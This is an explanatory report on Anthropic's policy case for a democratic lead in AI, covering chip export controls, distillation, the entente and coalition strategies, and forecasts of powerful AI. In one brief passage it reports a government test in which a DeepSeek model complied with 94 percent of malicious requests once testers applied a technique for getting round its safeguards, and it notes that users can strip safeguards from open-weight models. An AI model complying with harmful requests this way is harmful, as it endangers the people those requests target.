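# Anthropic's case for a democratic lead in AI and what it asks governments to do

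## Who is asking for what, and what should a reader know about AI chips first?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Since 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, especially China. Based on that position, the company has made a growing number of requests to governments, mostly to the US government.

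Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He worked at Google Brain and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became his co-founders at Anthropic. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said they left because they thought AI would have very large consequences and did not feel that OpenAI's leadership was taking this seriously enough.

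Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before the listing, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its policy requests involve the same tension, because Chinese AI companies compete with Anthropic for customers and a rule that keeps chips from them also weakens a competitor.

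Anthropic wants governments to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China, and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It wants governments to require testing of the most capable models and to have the power to block unsafe ones. Since September 2026, Amodei has also called for slower AI development and for safety coordination with China. Anthropic's other requests cover security at AI companies, electricity supply and support for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

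The latest version dates from 30 November 2026, weeks before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that change to alter the prospects for AI legislation. On China, Amodei asks Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights and confidential algorithms, and act more firmly against distillation, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (*Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

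### Training, running and compute

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called model weights. Training sets these weights. Computers feed the model a fragment of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, on many thousands of chips wired together, for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, which means entering a question and calculating an answer. Engineers call this inference.

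Both steps consist mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and the computing power they need is called compute. With more compute, a company can train a larger model and then serve more customers or run more copies at once. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes a third use that outsiders rarely see. Researchers find better training methods by trying many of them, and every trial takes chips.

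Amodei's interest in compute goes back to his years at OpenAI. Around 2019, he and his colleagues were among the first to notice that models using fairly simple algorithms improved at all kinds of mental tasks when trained with more computation and data. They measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and, as he told CFR, forecast that it would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, but they describe past results, and no law of physics guarantees that they will continue.

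### Why the best chips come from a few firms

A laptop's processor does varied tasks quickly, one after another, while an AI chip does thousands of identical small calculations at the same time, which suits training and inference far better. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, which game makers needed for similar arithmetic. A fast chip sits idle if data reach it slowly, so manufacturers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor.

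Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. Google and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic, also design their own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and their memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

TSMC's factories build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a machine called a lithography scanner shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material or deposit new material on top. Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer features, which allow more computing in the same area. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the best of them have a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML,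 a company in the Netherlands, sells them. A factory without EUV can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV scanner, but each extra exposure adds cost and chances for error.

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) means the machines used to make chips, including the etching and deposition tools that American and Japanese companies supply. As long as the machines run, they need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so Anthropic asks for limits on servicing as well as sales.

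Each of these companies spent decades and very large sums on its part of the process, and a newcomer would have to match all of them to build the whole chain at home. They are also based in the United States or in countries friendly to it. The supply of AI chips therefore passes through a few places, and the governments there can stop it if they cooperate. According to Anthropic, China has no access to EUV technology and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

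### What an export control does

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of a listed good abroad or makes the seller apply for a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on most commercial goods, including AI chips. It keeps the list, decides on licence applications and investigates violations.

For AI chips, the list depends largely on performance. One measure, total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Any such threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just under it. Nvidia produced a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers, and Anthropic later asked the government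 to control it too.

The Bureau also claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software, so its rules can apply to chips made in Taiwan. It has less control over foreign machinery. The Dutch and Japanese governments largely decide whether scanners made in their countries go to China.

Mark Dalton criticizes the export controls in *The Export Control Cascade—Part 1* (2026), a paper for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He lists four problems: smugglers move chips to China through third countries, Chinese companies rent computing power in the cloud, equipment makers in allied countries sell to China, and the executive branch changes the policy without Congress. Anthropic also objects to the first three, which it calls loopholes, but it wants Congress and the administration to close them, while Dalton wants Congress to re-examine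 the earlier rules before adding new ones.

Renting is the least obvious of the four. US export law covers the sale of chips, but a company in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Southeast Asia and use the chips there without buying any. Anthropic cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models this way.

### Open weights and distillation

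Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but a model is a file that a thief can copy after breaking into the right server. Anthropic and most other leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall these models once they are released, and users can remove any safeguards.

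Distillation copies much of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a second model to reproduce the answers, at a fraction of the cost of developing the first. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls it a distillation attack when a rival does this in bulk and against the terms of use, and says Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so. It has asked Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear. Distillation still takes compute, because the second model must also be trained, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to hamper it.

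### What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

Amodei dislikes the common term "artificial general intelligence" and writes of "powerful AI". He set out what he meant in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The shorter definition that Anthropic gave the White House in March 2025 has four properties:

1. Its intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
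2. It can use every interface open to a person who works at a computer: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
3. It can reason its way through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a very capable employee would.
4. It can act on the physical world through digital connections to laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

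The essay lists six properties and sets a slightly higher bar, describing a system "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner. The two properties that the later definition omits concern quantity. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work on separate tasks or together on one. Those two properties explain Amodei's summary, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They also tie the definition to chips, because the number of copies a country can run depends on how much compute it has.

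In January 2026, Amodei repeated the original definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. The 2028 paper uses "transformative AI" for the same level. Neither list comes with a test, so two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

### The main documents

Amodei publishes his essays on his personal website, and Anthropic publishes its papers on its own. He wrote the series' only newspaper article for the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. The essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" followed the same month, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose quality and low reported cost alarmed many people in Washington. The two most recent essays are "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026) and its sequel.

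| Date | Document | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei | The good that powerful AI could do, and a coalition of democracies to lead its development |
| January 2025 | Article in the *Wall Street Journal* | Amodei and Pottinger | Chip export controls as a way to keep the American lead |
| January 2025 | "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" | Amodei | Why DeepSeek's success makes the controls more important, in his view |
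| March 2025 | Submission on the AI Action Plan | Anthropic | Requests on testing, chip exports, lab security, energy, government use of AI and economic effects |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei | The dangers of powerful AI and possible defences |
| May 2026 | *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* | Anthropic | One future with a 12-to-24-month American lead, one with China close behind |
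| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | Five policy areas, from binding safety tests to a coalition that shares chips |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | A call to slow down, with a three-step plan that includes coordination with China |
| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei | Five principles for US legislation, including limits on AI that builds better AI |

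Anthropic's requests became more demanding in mid-2026. Until then, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic and other AI safety advocates had mostly sought measures that kept options open or made the technology more transparent to the public, such as disclosure laws, chip controls and job statistics. He called these measures insufficient but all that had seemed possible. He changed his mind about what was possible after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

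Anthropic published two longer policy papers alongside the June essay and promised substantial money to promote them. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out duties for the developers of the most capable models and public investments that would make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out. The *Economic Policy Framework* deals with AI's disruption of the labour market.

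## How does the argument for a democratic lead run?

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has set out the whole argument in one place. Parts of it appear in Amodei's essays and parts in the company's papers. Together they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power.
2. It can make repression permanent, because a dictator who has it no longer needs human enforcers.
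3. Whoever leads in AI sets the rules for it.
4. A close race discourages companies and governments from taking safety precautions.
5. Therefore, democracies must lead.

### The text behind each premise

Amodei made the claim about power most strongly in June 2026, when he called AI the likely "dominant source of military and economic power" for any nation. He reasoned that a virtual country of 100 million geniuses could put 10 million to work on each of military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Five months earlier he had imagined 50 million, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. If one state's military owned all the geniuses and other states had nothing similar, Amodei expected something like a war between humans and mice.

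The argument depends on the definition of powerful AI. When Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, asked how AI progress would turn into national power, Amodei began with that definition. AI that merely made office workers somewhat more productive would strengthen a country only as other useful software does. As current evidence, Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. That shows that armies want AI, which is a much weaker claim than that AI would make a country dominant.

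Amodei argues that a dictator needs police officers, soldiers and censors to obey orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most of them are willing to be. Machines would have no such limits. He describes drones that follow every citizen, and software that reads a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. An AI companion that learns about a person over years could shape their opinions. The population would have no comparable AI to resist with. He thinks this could happen even if no country conquered another, because the world could settle into rival autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

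Anthropic cites the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that it says humans alone could not achieve. The example supports the claim about scale better than the claim about enforcers, since those agencies still employ a great many people and no government has yet replaced its police with machines. The claim about permanence is a forecast, and Amodei himself wrote "potentially permanent".

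This premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because if democracies lead by a year or two, China can still build the same tools of repression a year or two later. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. In 2024 he suggested that democracies with better AI could open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, and give everyone an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. By 2026 he had added containment and an international taboo under which some uses of powerful AI for surveillance and propaganda would count as crimes against humanity. He gives few details of how anyone would enforce the taboo inside a nuclear-armed state.

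The claim about rules goes back to Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he wrote that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic put democratic leadership first among its concerns. The *2028* paper makes the claim most explicitly, arguing that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape its rules and norms, and so help decide whose security it protects.

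In *2028*, Anthropic also predicts that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That fear may be exaggerated. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety rules now proposed would cost the United States 1 to 2 percent, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute. The fear can also sustain itself. RAND, an American research institute, described in its newsletter a study that treats the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side presses ahead because it cannot trust the other to hold back.

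The argument also assumes that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so the question is who builds it first. In the introduction to his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because strong market forces drive it. Without this assumption, the premises about power and repression would support a worldwide ban on powerful AI just as well as a democratic lead.

### The entente strategy of 2024

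In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats in particular. He also recalled that American policymakers had once expected trade to liberalise China, which "very much didn't happen". Democracies would therefore have to work for a good outcome, and he proposed the entente strategy as a way to do so.

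A coalition of democracies would first secure its own AI supply chain. It would scale quickly by building bigger data centres and training bigger models before its rivals do, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Amodei hoped these moves would give the coalition a clear advantage in powerful AI, and he thought even a temporary one would be worth having.

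The coalition would then use its advantage to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more states accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain, in which they would stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

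Amodei hoped for what he called an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's prediction of a final triumph of liberal democracy seemed to be coming true. Amodei presented the strategy as his current best guess and warned that it would take extraordinarily wise decisions about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure.

Amodei credited the name and rough outline of the entente strategy to a forthcoming RAND paper. Researchers at CSET, a technology and security policy centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed in *Agile Alliances* that the United States and its allies shape AI along liberal democratic lines and guard against its authoritarian uses. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, observed that it was gaining support among American and allied specialists in national security, AI safety and technology.

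Timing is a weak point in the argument, because the coalition can threaten and bargain from strength only while it leads, and winning over most of the world takes years. Amodei's answer is that the coalition might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. The usual reason for expecting this is that AI can help build better AI, so the leader pulls away. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei expected this effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, because experiments, hardware and other practical limits would slow it. By January 2026 Amodei was worried about a "runaway advantage" for whichever country got there first. Other analysts are split, according to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with some expecting rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly and others expecting catching up to become slower and more expensive.

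### Four fronts and two futures

In May 2026 Anthropic described the competition with China as having four fronts. It considers intelligence, which means having the most capable models, the most important. Domestic adoption is how well a country uses AI in its companies and public services, and global distribution is whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. The last front, resilience, is a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic says little about resilience beyond naming it.

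The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation attacks. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China gets the capabilities of a 2028 American model only in 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Partners and talented scientists move towards the leader, which strengthens its position, and Beijing has reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

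In the other scenario, the gaps stay open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese economy and military have adopted them faster. Chinese military hackers have gained further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the poorer parts of the world on older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because its domestic market also uses American ones that are licensed, smuggled or rented abroad.

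Anthropic gives no probability for either future, and it ties each one to a single policy choice. It leaves out mixed cases, such as China catching up despite strict controls or falling well behind under loose ones. The scenarios show what Anthropic expects its own policies to achieve, but they give readers no way to test that expectation.

### The coalition of June 2026

A month later, Amodei returned to the coalition of democracies and gave it six operating goals. Members would:

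- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that companies face compatible standards;
- spread AI's economic and medical benefits, for instance by harmonising the approval of new drugs;
- defend one another, with shared intelligence and enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and computing power for classified work;
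- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- cooperate on economic policy if AI causes job losses that spread across borders.

The coalition would start with democracies and then admit states that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei wrote that ideally the whole world would eventually join, and that otherwise the coalition would at least be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside.

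| | Entente strategy (October 2024) | *2028* paper (May 2026) | Coalition (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A clear advantage, even a temporary one, and military superiority | A lead of 12 to 24 months that keeps growing | A bloc that controls the AI supply chain and defends its members |
| Offer to other countries | A share in AI's benefits | American chips and models | Chips, benefits and defence |
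| What a rival would have to do | Stop competing with the democracies | Cooperate with a stronger United States | Meet the coalition's standards |
| Rules for members | None specified | For elected governments to decide | Coordinated safety rules and safeguards against repression |

The coalition would ask a lot of America's allies. In the RAND study *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Marzia Giambertoni (2026) considers export controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that the lost revenue puts pressure on research that American AI hardware also relies on. She regards European scepticism about dependence on the United States as a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. A Dutch government would therefore give up sales by its flagship company in return for access to models that American companies control.

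### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The language of the argument has moved away from a decisive result. In 2024 Amodei hoped for a lasting victory like that of 1991. In the *2028* paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" instead. The change is smaller than it sounds, because in the same paper Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead, calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and ends by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

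Military superiority has also become less prominent in the argument. The entente strategy relied on it openly, while in the June essay Amodei sets a goal of mutual defence. But he also compares AI with nuclear weapons in that essay, and he still wants the democracies to be strong enough to contain their opponents.

Amodei's position on rules for AI companies changed more substantially. In January 2026 he still wanted legislation to begin with transparency. Laws such as those in California and New York would make developers disclose their safety practices but leave the choice of practices largely to the companies, and stricter rules would follow if evidence of danger emerged. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged Amodei's January essay entirely consistent with his earlier positions. In June Amodei called for binding rules, with compulsory tests by outsiders and a government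 power to block a model.

This also changed the foreign policy. He described the coalition as an international version of his domestic proposals, so members would have to regulate their own AI companies and limit their governments' use of AI. In 2024 he had set no such conditions for membership.

### Marines against swordsmen

In June 2026, Amodei illustrated the premise about power by saying that a country with powerful AI facing a country without it, or even one three years behind, could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

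The best objection comes from Amodei's own earlier work. In 2024 he argued that more intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force gains little from extra pilots when it has run out of planes. Experiments and building hardware both take time. He expected these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and to loosen only gradually. An army needs good designs for drones, ships and ammunition, but it also needs factories to produce them in quantity.

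Arena Magazine summed up his forecast for science as a century of progress in about a decade, or ten times the normal speed. As a rough calculation, if the leader moves at that speed for three years while its rival moves at the normal one, the leader gains 30 years of progress and the rival gains three, leaving a gap of 27 years. The gap stays the same if the rival then gets powerful AI too and both move equally fast. Twenty-seven years separate the armies of 1945 from those of 1918, which already had machine guns, aircraft and heavy artillery. Medieval swordsmen were five centuries or more behind the armies of 1945. By the same calculation, the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario would produce a gap of nine to 18 years.

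In Amodei's defence, some weapons, such as the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, don't need a factory. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new capability of that kind within weeks. Modern aircraft and missiles depend on computers and communications, so an army that has lost control of its networks may be unable to use even its newest weapons. The tenfold speed could also rise if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Neither point is enough to make the gap five centuries, but a gap of 27 years would probably decide most wars anyway.

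Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison, since no medieval army could threaten to destroy its opponent's cities. Amodei addressed this objection in January 2026, arguing that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. Or a country might gain control of another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a moment when a nuclear response made sense. He admitted that none of this may be feasible but argued that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

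This argument from caution is reasonable, but it only supports treating a large lead in AI as dangerous, and the comparison with the Marines implies more than that. The argument also gives a country that is behind a reason to fear for its deterrent, and perhaps to act before the leader is ready.

### Does the first developer's country set the rules?

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the premise about rules, and Amodei often refers to them. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Jordan Ryan, 2026) argues that he overlooks their main lesson. The nuclear age produced alliances, but it also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, both designed for rivals as well as friends.

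The early history supports Ryan. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed placing atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused. The American monopoly was not enough for the United States to set the rules for nuclear weapons, and effective rules came only after the two countries negotiated.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and it obliges all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. This is the best historical evidence for Anthropic's view that it matters who arrives first. But the five included the Soviet Union and China, so being early gave a country a privileged place whatever its form of government. The precedent therefore supports delaying China more than it supports the idea that one leader writes the rules for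 everyone.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model reflects some of its developer's choices, which helps Anthropic's case. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values it calls a constitution, and other developers make their own decisions about what a model should refuse. Anthropic cites a test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8 percent.

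It is hard to tell how much of that difference is due to the country, because companies in the same country also differ. Amodei has complained of a "disturbing negligence" about the sexualisation of children in the models of some AI companies, which he did not name.

The most widely used model may matter more than the most advanced one. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, an American conservative outlet, argues that most businesses do not need the best AI. It argues that a model with 80 percent of the capability at 20 percent of the cost would win far more customers, and that cheap Chinese models could become the world's default without ever being the most advanced. Anthropic accepts much of this when it warns that faster adoption and subsidised exports could outweigh China's deficit in intelligence. If so, the country with the second-best models could set the standards.

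Anthropic's argument about first access is stronger. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into foreign infrastructure before anyone else had one. This advantage depends on which state has jurisdiction over the company, not on rules or norms, and it supports the conclusion through the premise about power.

Ryan also objects to leaving the rules to a coalition. A biological weapon designed with AI would endanger people in every country, inside or outside the coalition. Inspectors need to see the places where the danger arises, some of which would be outside it, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them especially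 exposed. He proposes a UN General Assembly process to work out how to verify compliance, and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Ryan also addresses the objection that verification across hostile borders may be impossible. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiations, which Ryan takes as a reason to start early. Amodei would presumably reply that his coalition is open to everyone who meets its standards, and that a small group can agree on standards faster than the United Nations can. Speed matters a great deal if powerful AI is only a year or two away. But a coalition without China has no inspectors in the country that Anthropic considers most likely to overtake the United States. By September 2026 Amodei had added coordination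 with Beijing to his plan.

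## How soon did Anthropic expect powerful AI, and has the forecast held?

Anthropic's requests are urgent because the company expects powerful AI within a few years. Amodei first gave a date in October 2024, when he wrote that it could come "as early as 2026" but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. Three months later, in his essay on DeepSeek, he gave 2026 to 2027, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on AI forecasts. Anthropic and Amodei have since described the timing several times in different words.

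| Date | Document | Wording | Arrival it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted by The Decoder | "as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", noted by Lockwood | 2026 to 2027 | 2026 to 2027 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House (2025) | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
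| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page on the submission | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | By about spring 2027 |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
| May 2026 | *2028* | "expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" | By 2028 |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely" if scaling continues "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

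Part of the shift in the forecast is only a change in wording. Three of these statements give only the earliest date powerful AI might arrive, while the March 2025 web page gives the date Anthropic expected it. The web page credits the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay, which had only called 2026 possible. In the submission, Anthropic is more careful about 2026, but it tells the White House in the introduction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

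The earliest date for powerful AI became about a year later, going from 2026 in October 2024 to 2027 by January 2026. The latest date has hardly changed, since "by 2028" is close to "during this Administration". In January 2026 Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. The web page's forecast period ends in spring 2027.

### Why Anthropic expects it soon

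Amodei's first reason is scaling laws, the steady improvement of models as companies add computing power. In January 2026 he said that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, but that some of the best engineers he knew now left almost all their coding to it. He reasoned that if this decade-long trend continues, which he called "not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

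Scaling laws alone cannot predict when powerful AI will arrive. They relate computing power to test scores, and no formula converts a test score into the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner, so Amodei has to judge where on the curve that level lies. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a large margin for a forecast that puts powerful AI one or two years away. He also said he had not foreseen how far ahead coding would get.

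Amodei's second reason is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2024 he expected this effect to be modest. By January 2026 he thought the current generation of models might be one to two years from building the next one without help. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of this effect.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project, and AI can't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. If AI takes over 80 percent of the work, the limit rises to five times as fast. A runaway loop would require AI to take over nearly all of the work, including deciding which experiments get the chips.

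### How close are the systems of late 2026?

Progress in mathematics is the strongest evidence that AI is reaching the intellectual level in Amodei's definition. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch added its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

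Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, included such tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

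The training method probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run code, and hard when an idea's value becomes clear only years later. Scientists often win Nobel Prizes for choosing a question that others had overlooked, so a model can score almost perfectly on FrontierMath and still lack much of what Amodei's definition requires.

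The definition also requires a system to use every interface open to a person at a computer. Leading models can already browse the internet, operate a mouse and keyboard, and work with text, images and sound. But Amodei's original version requires more skill at all of this than the most capable people have, and models are still far from that in ordinary office software and in research. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for the systems that serve its models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

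### Hours, days or weeks

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence on how well AI models work alone for long periods. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 Amodei cited a horizon of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

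The horizon has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 16 hours of March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, would become roughly a 40-hour working week by August and four working weeks by about April 2027, which would fit Anthropic's forecast very well. But a system that fails half the time is not the "very capable employee" of the definition, and the tasks tested mostly have checkable results.

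OpenAI's data on its own research show weaker results. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's standard of succeeding half the time, OpenAI's agents therefore had a horizon of less than four hours in real research, when METR's own tasks were too short to measure the best models.

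Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have badly overestimated AI, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. His argument is weaker for Claude, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and he uses little data on Claude. OpenAI's researchers also value their agents highly despite the failures. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

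### Can AI do AI research?

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, and a person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it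 would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

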